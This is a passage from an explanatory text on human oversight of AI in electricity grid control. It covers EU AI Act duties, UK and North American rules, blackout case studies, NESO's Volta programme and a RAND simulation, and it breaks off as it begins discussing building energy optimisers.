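The provider judges for itself whether a condition applies, and must document and register its conclusion. A system that profiles people cannot qualify for an exception. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's health, reliability or behaviour.

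In its draft, the European Commission interprets the conditions strictly. A program that collects the latest meter readings into one table for an operator might count as preparatory, but one that recommends which district to cut would not, because a specific recommendation plays a decisive part in the decision. A supplier also cannot split a load-shedding program into a forecaster, a ranking tool and a display, then claim an exception for each. The draft treats them as one system if their combined output materially influences the decision.

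Human review matters most in the condition about patterns in past decisions. The review must be "meaningful and comprehensive", and the reviewer must consider the evidence behind the original assessment as well as the program's output. Merely clicking to accept each flagged discrepancy would not be enough.

These exceptions probably matter little for electricity. McCann FitzGerald reason that a system that directly protects the infrastructure does more than the narrow, supporting tasks Article 6(3) allows. Most energy software falls outside Annex III anyway because it is not a safety component, so its providers do not have to document and register their reasoning, as they would if they relied on an exception.

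### What the provider must build under Article 14

Article 14 sets out the oversight that a high-risk system must make possible. The 2026 amendment did not change its wording. Its five paragraphs are easiest to follow when applied to the load-shedding program, assuming the program is high-risk.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In principle, the word "effectively" rules out nominal oversight. But the article sets no minimum catch rate or maximum number of false overrides, so the provider and the authorities have to work out what counts as effective.

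Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore can't sell an inaccurate program and leave the engineer to correct its errors.

Paragraph 3 requires measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the product, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the supplier might build in a warning that appears when the list of protected addresses is more than a week old, and instruct the grid company to have someone check the list before each shift. The instruction costs the supplier less than the warning, but the check is easier to skip.

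Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

(a) They must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance. The engineer would need to know that the address list can be out of date.

(b) They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. This requirement is modest, because an engineer who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong list at the end of a long shift.

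(c) They must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. If the screen shows "priority 2" beside a district, the engineer has to know whether that means the district will lose power early or late.

(d) They must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing a power cut restores the supply but can't undo injuries suffered during it, so for load shedding, the ability to refuse a cut in advance matters more than the ability to reverse it.

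(e) They must be able to intervene or to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state may be the hardest part to provide, because a load-shedding program that stops halfway may leave the grid short of power. The supplier and the grid company therefore need a fallback that can finish shedding the load.

Paragraph 5 requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications. It has no bearing on energy supply.

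A grid company could comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act by having a person supervise a system without approving each decision (a "human on the loop"). The words "as appropriate and proportionate" also leave room for systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene. If a program sheds load in half a second, an engineer has little chance to disregard its output. She can still switch the program off before a storm if the supplier has told her that it performs badly in storms and has given her another way to shed load.

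### What the deployer must do under Article 26

Article 26 requires the deployer, the company using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Without this, the provider's work would achieve little, because the person overseeing the system could be untrained or powerless. The authority requirement is the closest the Act comes to ruling out an arrangement in which an engineer is formally responsible for a decision she isn't allowed to change. Support could reasonably include enough time and staff, although the Act doesn't specify this.

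The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, but it may organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the grid company maintains the list of protected addresses, it could breach this duty by using a list from last spring.

The deployer has to monitor the system in use. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. In practice this means it needs a fallback, since a grid company can't stop balancing supply and demand while it waits for a repair. The deployer also has to report serious incidents, which include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It must keep the system's automatic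 logs for at least six months, so that someone can reconstruct a bad decision. Before using the system in a workplace, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives.

The Act does much less for people who lose power than for the professionals who use the system, which is the imbalance that Ji criticises. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but it excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III. Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a system, makes the same exclusion. The residents of the care home would have to rely on other laws, such as data-protection law if the program had decided about them as individuals.

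Providers or deployers that breach their main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union has moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The date for AI in products covered through Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns that these dates are fixed, even if the standards are not finished by then.

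High-risk systems already in service before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private grid company could therefore install a load-shedding program in 2026 and run it for years without Article 14 ever applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. For a program that learns from data, the exemption will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

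Article 4 sets a weaker duty that already applies to AI systems of every risk class. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. The July amendment softened this duty, and companies don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of AI literacy.

### The Commission's electricity examples

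The draft guidelines came out on 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Florence School of Regulation reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the final version should follow by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early October.

The draft covers electricity mainly through nine examples, which also appear on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page for companies seeking help with the Act.

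| AI system | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar or drone controls guarding a site's perimeter | Yes | They directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | No separate reason, but it concerns critical functions |
| Demand forecasting for grid optimisation | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
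| Assistant that predicts consumption and makes recommendations | No | No direct safety function |
| Outage warnings to a control-room operator | No | One precaution among several, which doesn't act by itself |
| Anomaly detection whose output an operator checks | No | It enriches decision-making and has no direct safety function |
| Human-supervised forecasts of grid imbalances | No | No direct link between the system and potential harm |
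| Quality checks on photographs of new electricity meters | No | No direct safety function |
| Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

Some of these results make sense, because a mistaken comment on a photograph of an electricity meter is unlikely to cause a citywide blackout, and operators usually have time to correct a demand forecast.

The two anomaly detectors are harder to tell apart because both look for unusual patterns in data from a working grid and give their results to people. One possible distinction is that the high-risk tool serves specific critical functions, such as shutdown, while the other may only supply material for later improvements. The draft mentions later improvements as an example of the excluded use, but it also excludes a tool that detects anomalies while the grid is operating "so that they are checked by the human operator".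 An operator checking a live anomaly may well be deciding about stability or load, so a supplier could not be confident which example described its product.

### Whether an operator's presence removes the duty

These examples suggest a weakness in the whole scheme. Article 14 is meant to make human oversight effective, but if a tool falls outside Annex III because a person makes the final decision, the provider has no duty under that article to help the person understand the tool's limits, resist automation bias or interpret its output.

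The European Commission's general principle is that a provider can't make a system low-risk just by requiring a person to take part. Human involvement can't change what a system is for, so it doesn't affect whether the system matches Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists this first among its key takeaways from the Commission's draft. Human involvement can affect the Article 6(3) exceptions, but only as evidence that the system's task really is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

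The European Commission's reasons for particular examples fit this principle less well. It excludes outage warnings from the high-risk category partly because the tool doesn't act by itself and "only enriches the decision-making options" of the control room. But the high-risk anomaly detector doesn't act by itself either. It supports human decisions, so an operator's involvement can't explain why the two tools are classified differently.

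Another argument in the draft is that even a wrong outage warning would not create an outage. That is true of a false alarm, unless the operator reacts badly, but a tool can also fail to give a warning. Suppose operators have relied on a tool for three years and stopped checking a particular set of readings themselves. If the tool then misses an overloaded line, nobody switches the load in time, and the missed warning contributes to a blackout.

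The Commission's better reason is that the warning is one of several precautions and isn't essential for safe operation. If separate protection would disconnect the line before anyone was hurt, the tool's failure may endanger nobody, even if no operator is watching. The draft takes into account backup systems that could prevent the harm.

The draft does not apply even this reason consistently. It treats as high-risk a program that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, although it describes the program as an additional safety component that bridge managers don't need to run the bridge. It also treats as high-risk a program that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. Neither program seems obviously closer to physical harm than one that warns that a city is about to lose power.

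Imbalance forecasts, which predict the gap between supply and demand over short periods such as 15 minutes, show the difficulty most clearly. A human worker supervises them. The draft says a malfunction could mislead market participants, affect grid stability and lead to problems with the electricity supply, but it still excludes the system because the link to harm isn't direct. The word "direct" does not appear in the new Article 6(1b), which covers systems whose failure *would* endanger health and safety. The exclusion could still be defended, because "would" can reasonably be read as requiring more than a chain of possible events. The draft appeared two months before the amendment took effect, so the final guidelines will need to address the question.

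The worry is therefore partly justified. A supplier can't take a product out of the high-risk class by adding an approval button, but the draft's electricity examples suggest that it can often do so by designing and selling the product as advice to an operator who remains in charge. The description must be honest, because the European Commission looks at the product's marketing and technical documents as a whole, and a disclaimer in the terms of service won't exempt a product promoted for high-risk uses. A grid company that buys such an advisory tool can still write Article 14's requirements into the contract, which would be sensible if its engineers will rely on the tool during emergencies.

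### Britain: licence conditions and Ofgem's advice

Ofgem's approach doesn't depend on whether a product is a safety component. Its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), published on 13 May, is for everyone who works with AI in the sector, from network companies to software developers and consumer groups. It describes good practice and creates no new obligations. The binding rules are still the companies' licence conditions, which include treating consumers fairly and having the capability to operate, and general law on data protection, equality, human rights, and health and safety. Based on its current understanding, Ofgem considers this framework adequate for AI, but it may change its view as the technology develops.

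Ofgem's guidance asks for oversight and controls that suit both the AI and its intended use. A company should have clear lines of accountability from design to decommissioning, and strong governance should include "robust independent challenge". Scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. Ofgem's examples range from software whose failure would hardly affect safety to decisions about linked national infrastructure that could cause power cuts. Companies should also consider how people might misuse a system, deliberately or not. For example, an engineer might treat a rough forecast as a precise one, so the risk assessment should cover how people interact with the system.

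The second edition puts more weight on transparency and explainability, the extent to which people can understand how a system reached its output. Ofgem held workshops on both subjects in January and February 2026, and added a good practice to reflect the spread of more advanced systems, including agentic ones that carry out a series of actions by themselves. The edition also states that AI systems can't be fully tested or fully explained. An engineer therefore can't expect a full account of why a program chose the northern district, but she can ask what data it used, when someone last updated them and what would have changed the result.

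Companies in the AI Reg Lab of July 2026, where they discussed real or hypothetical uses of AI with an independent panel, were stricter about explanation. The findings, which Ofgem published on 13 August, concern large investment decisions. Participants concluded that nobody should rely on a recommendation for such a decision if they can't explain or challenge it. This makes more sense as a demand for enough explanation to challenge the result, because a strict reading, combined with the statement that AI can't be completely explained, would rule out most AI. Participants also wanted decision-makers to see the underlying data and assumptions and to have an auditable record of how the output was produced and used.

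They also thought companies should oversee the decision as well as the model, by settling who reviews, challenges, approves and documents each recommendation. Even if a model passes all its technical tests, the investment committee may receive its answer as a single number on the last page of a report. Validation and human oversight should be stronger when more money is at stake or the risk to safety is greater.

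People who review recommendations like these can also lose skills through lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned. The guidance has a section on the competencies organisations need, and the lab's participants said employees must have the skills and confidence to understand and question what AI produces. The last point is the participants' view, and taking part in the lab does not give a company regulatory approval.

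### North America: certified operators

US rules for large power grids focus on the people in the control room. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards cover the bulk power system, roughly the large power stations and high-voltage lines, and mostly leave local distribution to the states.

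Standard PER-003 requires the organisations that run the grid in real time to staff the relevant positions with system operators who hold a valid NERC certificate. To get one, an operator has to show competence in areas such as balancing supply and demand, operating the transmission system and handling emergencies. PER-005 requires training based on the tasks that operators perform. For organisations whose facilities could trigger a wide-area failure, this includes emergency training on a simulator or something similar.

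Under TOP-001, a transmission operator must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by issuing Operating Instructions. Generators and local distributors must comply with an instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating *personnel*, and a system operator as an individual at a control centre. On a plain reading, a command issued by a program alone would not be an Operating Instruction, so nobody would have to obey it under this rule.

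NERC's standards keep a qualified person in charge of the grid's wider operation without requiring a person to approve every action. Automatic controls adjust generators every few seconds, and the standards require schemes that shed load automatically when the grid's frequency falls too low. Emergency plans must also provide for operators to shed load manually, and must minimise the overlap between the customers in the manual and automatic schemes.

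Unlike the AI Act, the NERC standards apply to the operator regardless of which tools she uses. An outage-warning program that falls outside Article 14 in Europe would still inform a certified operator with the authority to act in an American transmission control room. But the NERC standards give the program's supplier no general duty to make it understandable, and a certificate shows that an operator knows how to run a grid, not that she would notice a plausible but wrong recommendation. The difference from Europe is smaller than the AI Act alone suggests, because a separate 2017 EU regulation requires transmission companies to train and certify their real-time operators.

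### American-led advice on AI in industrial equipment

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with other American agencies and partners from countries including Australia, Britain, Canada and Germany. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, such as switches, pumps and turbines. The document is non-binding guidance for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

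Its four principles are to understand AI, to consider carefully whether and how to use it in operational technology, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies hold that people remain responsible for safety. They recommend keeping a human in the loop for important decisions and advise against letting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make safety decisions in industrial settings. They also want AI systems to be able to fail without bringing down the equipment they help control, so operators need a way to bypass the AI or return to manual control.

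The agencies also warn that operators who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. This makes a manual fallback less reliable the longer it goes unused. Control rooms covered by PER-005's simulator rule must already practise handling emergencies regularly. The standard doesn't specifically require them to practise with their AI tools switched off, so a company that wants to follow the agencies' advice has to add that exercise itself.

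## Human intervention in electricity grid control

Practice with the AI tools switched off prepares engineers only for events slow enough for a person to respond to. Many grid events are faster. Grid operators are responsible both for short circuits, which need a response within a fraction of a second, and for decisions about next week's maintenance, which can wait for a meeting.

### From milliseconds to days

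The fastest kind of control is protection. When lightning or a fallen tree causes a short circuit on a high-voltage line, a relay detects the surge in current and a circuit breaker disconnects the line, usually in about a tenth of a second. Engineers calculate the current at which the relay should operate, then set and test the relay, long before the fault. Afterwards, they check the recordings to see whether it worked as they intended.

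Frequency control takes seconds. European grids run at 50 hertz (the current alternates fifty times a second), and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. If a large power station fails, the spinning turbines in other stations slow the fall for a few moments, which gives batteries and automatic governors time to add power. If they can't add enough, relays start to disconnect customers at frequencies that engineers chose in advance. Control room operators' main job is to keep enough automatic reserve available and replace it after use, because another power station may fail the same day.

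In dispatch, which takes minutes, operators tell power stations, batteries and other providers to raise or lower their output, either to match supply with demand or to relieve an overloaded line. Operators make most of their live decisions during dispatch, so software that recommends actions can help them most at this stage.

Planners forecast demand, schedule power stations and choose when to take lines out of service for repair. This work takes hours or days, so they have time to question a forecast or repeat a calculation. However, control room operators may discover a planning mistake only when they need a power station that is cold and would take hours to start.

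### The time an intervention needs

To prevent harm, a person has to detect that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do and do it. Her intervention is useful only if

detect + diagnose + decide + act < time to harm.

The time to act includes the time the equipment needs to respond, which may be much longer than it takes to send the instruction.

The condition gives opposite results for two common dangers. An overloaded line heats up, expands and sags, and may touch a tree and short-circuit. This often takes many minutes because metal warms gradually. Voltage can fail much faster. Power stations and other equipment hold it steady by supplying or absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. If they run out of capacity to do this, the voltage moves out of its safe range and equipment disconnects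 to protect itself, which makes the voltage worse. The times in the table are invented.

| Step | Slow line overload | Fast voltage collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 minute | 2 seconds |
| Diagnose | 4 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Decide | 3 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Act | 6 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Total | 14 minutes | 47 seconds |
| Time to harm | 20 minutes | 20 seconds |

The engineer can deal with the overload with six minutes to spare. Most of the time to act is spent waiting for the power station to change its output, so she couldn't save much by working faster. But if the alarm fails and she learns of the overload only when a colleague telephones after ten minutes, the total becomes 23 minutes and she is too late, even though she works just as quickly.

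The operator cannot stop the voltage collapse, which is over before she has understood it. If an AI system diagnoses the problem in one second and recommends an action, the total falls to 18 seconds, which in theory lets her intervene with two seconds to spare. But she needed thirty seconds to diagnose the problem herself, so she can hardly check the system's diagnosis in ten. Her approval would delay the action by ten seconds and add almost no judgement. The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because she also needs enough time for a real check.

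A control room that wants to rely on human intervention also has to plan for slow responses, because averages can mislead. If the power station usually responds in six minutes but occasionally takes thirteen, the overload case sometimes takes 21 minutes, one minute more than is available.

Effective oversight also depends on the number of cases. If an engineer needs two minutes to assess each proposed instruction and receives forty an hour, she has eighty minutes of work for every hour. A queue forms, and she may reach an instruction too late to stop it, even if stopping it would have been easy earlier. This is a practical problem in Britain because NESO's control room now issues so many instructions.

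Operators can lengthen the time to harm by keeping a margin. The usual rule, known as N-1, is to run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any single line or power station without overloading anything else. After such a loss, the grid still works but may not survive another, so operators have to rearrange it promptly. For many sudden failures, the margin gives them half an hour to do so. It also costs money, since cheaper power stations may have to run below their full output.

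### Deciding in advance and deciding live

For functions that take milliseconds or seconds, people have to exercise control beforehand. They set limits on what the automatic system may do, test it against faults they can foresee, and provide a fallback for when it fails. For example, engineers might limit how much a program that steadies the frequency can change the output of batteries per second, and replay recordings of past disturbances to see how it would have responded. If the program stopped working, a simple controller in each battery could take over.

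A limit gives little protection if the program can change it, or if the limit relies on the same faulty data as the program. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that discusses surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that don't use AI. For example, an ordinary protective relay will disconnect an overloaded cable whatever the AI system has calculated, because it measures the current itself.

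People have time to approve slower decisions case by case. An operator can check a proposed change in a power station's output against other readings, and a planner can refuse to take a line out of service when storms are likely.

Voltage may collapse in seconds, but someone decides the day before which power stations will be available to control it, and there is time to review that decision. People who can't intervene in an emergency may therefore still be responsible for how well the grid was prepared for it.

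### Handover to the operator

When an automatic system on the grid hands control to an operator, as the autopilot did to the pilots of Air France Flight 447, the operator has to be able to act at once. This requires knowing the current state of the grid, including which equipment is out of service, how much margin remains and what the automatic system has been doing. An operator who has been making the adjustments already knows most of this, while one who has been watching a screen on which nothing seemed to happen has to find it out as the problem gets worse.

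Automation that works well can hide a developing problem from the operator until there is little time left to fix it. Suppose a program has been holding up the voltage in one region all afternoon by drawing more and more reactive power from three power stations. The voltage on the operator's screen stays normal throughout. At ten past five the power stations reach their limits, and the program hands over control with five minutes left before customers lose supply. The operator sees a sudden drop in voltage, although the problem has been developing for three hours. If she needs seven minutes to work this out, customers lose supply before she can act. An alert at half past three, when the power stations still had some capacity left, would have given her a manageable problem.

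Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of alerts from AI decision-support tools can overload operators, who may then respond late or misread what matters. A second ISO document they cite, on controlling AI systems, covers how easily people can observe a system, how control passes between people and the system, and how the system reacts to uncertainty. They conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor and interrupt the system and take control in time. For a grid, this must include the minutes an operator needs to understand the situation after taking over.

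### North America, 14 August 2003

On a summer afternoon in Ohio, operators had the minutes but lacked the picture. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), traced it to the area around Cleveland and Akron, where a company called FirstEnergy ran the grid. (All times are local.)

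At about 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working without alerting the operators, who took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had gone wrong. The main server running the software failed at 14:41 and the backup at 14:54. Both failures sent automatic messages to the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08, but this did not restore the alarms. The operators still didn't know that the alarms had failed, and the computer staff didn't ask them whether the alarms were working.

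Three important high-voltage lines then failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. None was carrying more than its rated load, and the first was at only about 44%. They short-circuited because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines in the area began to fail too.

FirstEnergy's operators did receive clues that their alarm system had failed. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, American Electric Power, called about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm to confirm it. More calls followed. At 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the alarms had stopped, someone in the control room finally told the computer staff that the system was evidently not updating.

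A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, should have provided a second check, but its own program for estimating the condition of the grid was not working effectively for most of the afternoon. An analyst had fixed an error in the program around 13:00 but forgot to turn its automatic operation back on, and it was not running properly again until 16:04. At 16:05:57, another major line, Sammis-Star, disconnected. The failure spread across the region and was largely complete by 16:13.

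People could have changed the outcome before 16:05. NERC found that FirstEnergy broke its operating rules by not returning the grid to a safe condition within thirty minutes of losing the first line. The investigators also calculated that shedding 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. That would have meant deliberately cutting off hundreds of thousands of customers, a hard decision for an operator who believes the grid is running normally.

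By then, knowing the true state of the grid might not have been enough, because FirstEnergy had no way to shed so much load in that area within minutes, according to NERC's investigators. In terms of the time condition, the failed alarms delayed detection and diagnosis by more than an hour, and the lack of a prepared way to shed load would have slowed action too. Operators had a better chance to intervene just after 15:05, when only one of the three lines was out and they could still have tried milder measures, such as changing the output of power stations. Once the cascade began, lines and power stations disconnected too fast for any control room to follow.

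### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The control room had far less time in the Iberian blackout. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up an expert panel to investigate, and the panel's factual report of October 2025 gives the sequence of events almost to the millisecond. Power and voltage on the grid oscillated for a few minutes from 12:03 and again from 12:19.

Operators responded to the oscillations by reducing Spain's exports to France, changing how a direct-current link between the two countries was running, and reconnecting lines in southern Spain. These measures reduced the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to produce reactive power. The response was reasonable, but it left less margin against overvoltage.

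At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation from the grid. Solar and wind plants in several other provinces disconnected between 12:33:16 and 12:33:18. Plants that had been absorbing reactive power stopped doing so, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:21 protection equipment had cut the alternating-current lines to France. By 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the loss near Granada, the Spanish and Portuguese grids had collapsed.

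Nobody could have diagnosed this and acted within 27 seconds, and fast automatic defences can only handle the dangers their designers anticipated. Automatic load shedding operated in the last few seconds but did not save the grid. It is designed to correct a power shortage, which lowers the frequency, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage.

People did have choices earlier. A Spanish government committee found in June 2025 that the grid had too little capacity to control voltage that day. The operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled ten conventional power stations that could help, but it did not replace one that became unavailable the evening before. According to the committee, Red Eléctrica did ask for another plant in the south a few minutes before the collapse, but that plant needed about an hour and a half to start. The control room had detected a problem and decided how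 to respond, but its instruction could not take effect in time.

The committee also found that several power stations absorbed too little reactive power, and that some plants disconnected when they should have stayed on. Red Eléctrica stressed these failures and defended its own planning, while the electricity companies blamed the grid operator. The rules were also weak, because most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to useful power and so didn't adjust when the voltage changed. Control-room staff could do nothing about that at 12:33, though regulators and engineers could have changed it years before.

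In Ohio a conventional alarm program failed, and in Spain the main problem was voltage control. Neither inquiry attributed the blackout to AI, but both blackouts are useful test cases for AI in a control room. An AI tool that detected the missing alarms in Ohio might have given operators most of an hour more to respond. In Spain, a tool might have helped if it had flagged problems with the plan the previous evening, but recommending actions to a person at 12:33 would have made no difference.

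### NESO's Volta programme

Britain's grid operator, NESO, is developing AI mainly for the slower decisions. *Volta programme*, by programme manager Roya Ahmadi, presents NESO's plan to use machine learning to help its control room schedule and dispatch electricity. The programme began with a vision that Tapestry, Google's electricity grid project, created for NESO.

The programme responds to the growing uncertainty from wind, solar and many small batteries and generators. Under the plan, machine-learning models would estimate demand, renewable output and the state of the network as a range of possible paths with probabilities. Optimisers would then calculate, from fifteen minutes to two hours ahead, how much each power station should produce and how much reserve to hold to keep the network within safe limits at the lowest cost. Operators would get tools to compare scenarios and their risks.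 Xinhua reports that one project, the Grand Optimiser, is meant to join several digital models that work over different periods, which NESO says could simplify control-room processes and reduce costs.

A range of forecasts shows uncertainty that a single forecast leaves out, and it could help an operator see trouble early. If the most likely path is safe but one path in twenty ends with an overloaded line in ninety minutes, the operator has time to act inexpensively. However, the operator also has more to interpret, and can't confirm the model's one-in-twenty probability with a meter reading.

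Ahmadi lists "enhanced or automated operator decision support" among the aims, which leaves open how much the operator would still decide. An operator could reasonably approve a plan every fifteen minutes, but probably could not also approve each of the many instructions that follow from it. She would probably supervise most of them by setting limits and intervening in unusual cases.

NESO's roadmap, updated in the third quarter of 2025 and running to the end of 2027, includes robustness tests of the dispatch software and periods of "shadowing", first for parts of the system in the control room and later for the whole chain. In shadowing, a new program normally runs on live data while the existing system stays in charge, so staff can compare the two without risk to the grid. This is a sensible way to find an optimiser that proposes impossible instructions. However, because nobody carries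 out the new program's instructions, shadowing can't show how generators and batteries would have reacted to them. It also can't show whether operators who had come to rely on the program would still notice a bad instruction.

### The British review and greater autonomy

The UK government has also asked what would happen if software took over more of the decisions. The terms of reference for its *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025) raised the prospect of "autonomous grids". In September 2026 the government published Lucy Yu's resulting report, *The Grid We Need Now*, on the page for Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks* (2025), which lists four areas of recommendation: "establishing clear governance for increasing autonomy", risk-based operation and planning, benefits for consumers from flexible demand, and faster use of AI tools that already work.

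Two of the more specific recommendations directly concern human control. According to Xinhua, the review proposes a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network. It also recommends replacing preparation for fixed worst cases with continuous assessments of the likelihood and impact of disruptions, which would guide grid operation by 2035 and grid planning by 2036. The aim is to save money while keeping the grid at least as reliable.

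The second proposal would change what operators oversee. Suppose a line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a calm day and a 1 in 50 chance in a storm (invented figures). A fixed rule requires the same precautions on both days. A risk-based rule would allow fewer on the calm day and might require more in the storm, which seems a better use of money. But an engineer can check a fixed rule with an ordinary calculation, by removing each line from a model of the grid in turn and seeing whether the others can carry the load, whereas under a risk-based rule she also has to trust the probabilities.

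If those probabilities are wrong, the grid may run with too little margin, leaving less time to intervene in any later problem. The first line to fail in Ohio was carrying less than half its rated load. A model that estimated risk from load alone would have rated it among the safest lines in the area and missed the actual danger, which was a tree. The important human decisions under this approach would therefore include how much risk to accept, what evidence to base the probabilities on, and when to return to the fixed rule. People would have to make most of these decisions well before an emergency, and a national testing centre could help by checking the models against events not used to train them.

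The recommendations are not yet binding. The UK government says it will respond mainly through an AI for Clean Energy Strategy, which may lead to changes in funding, legislation or regulation. Its call for evidence, open until 6 November 2026, covers how control and accountability would shift as optimisation becomes more automatic, and what risks could arise when many AI-enabled components interact.

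### A simulated grid with and without AI

Some early evidence on that last question comes from the RAND study mentioned earlier in connection with shared errors, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025). The study simulated a grid on which some operators have AI and others don't. Its "operators" are companies that generate electricity and companies that buy it for groups of customers, so the results don't describe engineers in a control room.

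They adapted a game from earlier research. Generators choose how much power to produce and buyers choose how much to take, each for their own benefit. The simulation measures the result for everyone together, roughly as

total welfare = benefits to buyers − cost of generation − λ × |supply − demand|,

where λ is large enough to make any mismatch between supply and demand expensive. At each step some players lose their communications at random, and one player gets a turn to change its plan. If it is still connected, it chooses among its options with a probability proportional to exp(*T* × *u*), where *u* is the benefit it expects from an option and *T* sets how reliably it picks the best one. Poor choices are therefore unlikely but still possible.

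In the main experiment, having AI meant that a player could consider every possible option, rather than only those close to their current plan. Between one and twelve players on each side had AI, and each case ran 50 times for 1,000 steps. With one AI user on each side, total welfare climbed slowly towards its best level. With a few more, it climbed faster and stayed fairly steady. As the number grew further, welfare climbed faster still, but more runs then fell to a much worse level.

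The size of the mistakes explains this. If a generator producing 100 megawatts can choose only between 95 and 105, its worst choice is wrong by a few megawatts, and the next player can easily make up the difference. If it can choose anything from 0 to 200, a rare bad choice can unbalance the grid by 100 megawatts. The next player may be unable to correct that because it is on the wrong side of the market or has reached its own limits, or it may make a bad choice too. In the paper, the players without AI helped to keep the whole system stable because their small steps slowed the swings. RAND's summary for general readers gives them a less useful role.

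The researchers also separately tested three other advantages for AI users: more frequent turns, fewer lost connections and a better chance of picking the best option. None produced the same dramatic change. The simulation therefore shows that, in this model, many players with freedom to make large changes can harm a grid, not that AI as such does. A company could give the same freedom to a person or a simple program.

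Even this result warrants caution, because the working paper has not been formally peer reviewed and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the findings of the game they started from. Their model leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, and it represents AI only as a longer list of options. They acknowledge that another algorithm might behave differently.

The paper recommends human oversight, or keeping AI away from critical positions, but its simulation contains no human overseer, so it cannot show that one would help. The paper also suggests that a central authority able to coordinate several players at once might recover the losses. Control rooms play a similar role in real grids, but they would have to act before the swings do damage.

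The evidence is more directly about limits. When the researchers restricted AI users to small changes too, the runs settled at a stable level and avoided the worst outcome. The best possible result is roughly zero, but that level was about 65 times further below zero than the average when only one player on each side could choose freely. The researchers think a somewhat wider limit might do better.

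## Human-set limits in building and household energy control

Limiting AI users to small changes kept the simulated grid stable but somewhat reduced its performance, and someone had to decide how tight the limit should be. The people who set up heating, cooling or charging software make the same kind of decision. A program that adjusts a building every five minutes makes about 105,000 adjustments a year, too many for anyone to sensibly approve one by one. But they all follow from a few numbers that a person entered at the start, which someone can review in an afternoon.

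### How an optimiser chooses a plan

A typical objective function for a heated building adds three things together:

total = energy cost + (carbon price × emissions) + (discomfort weight × discomfort).

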